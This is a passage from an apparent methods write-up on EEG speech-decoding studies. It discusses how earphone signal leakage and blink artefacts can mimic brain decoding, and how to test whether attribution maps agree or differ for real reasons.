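|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 29.6 points | 14.8 points |
| KU Leuven | 31.2 points | 30.8 points |
| DTU | 31.6 points | 31.5 points |

On the older data sets, the direction of time makes almost no difference. Alavi and Williamson think the earphones leaked an electrical copy of the sound into nearby electrodes. Such a leak has no delay, but because speech loudness changes slowly, the leaked signal also matches the sound slightly earlier or later. They haven't confirmed the leak, and they don't count the KU Leuven and DTU results as brain decoding.

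MAESTRO used loudspeakers across a room, and its result is in the expected direction. But half the contribution remains when the EEG comes from before the sound, so the same slow changes in loudness may be helping there too. Eye or muscle responses to speech would also come after the sound, so they would pass this check.

### Agreement and disagreement between people

The older listening data sets also show that agreement between people proves little. When Alavi and Williamson tested on new listeners, the EEG's contribution was positive for all 16 people in KU Leuven and all 18 in DTU. Chance can't explain such consistent results, but signal leaking from the earphones into the EEG can, because everyone wore earphones.

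Attribution maps from different people's decoders can also agree for reasons unrelated to what the decoders learned. Gradient × input tends to give high scores where the voltage is large, and blinks produce large voltages at the front of the head, so nine people's maps might all highlight the forehead. If the maps agree just as well after a researcher randomises every decoder's weights, the agreement comes from the recordings and the attribution formula.

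Disagreement between maps doesn't show that they are wrong either, since the gradient maps of persons A, B and C all differ and each correctly describes its own decoder. To check whether maps differ only because the attribution method is noisy, a researcher can score each person's map on the other people's decoders, as with the retrained speech networks. Nine maps scored on nine decoders give 81 scores, but the analysis should reduce these to one number per person. That number is the difference, on the person's own decoder, between the score of their own map and the average score of the other eight.
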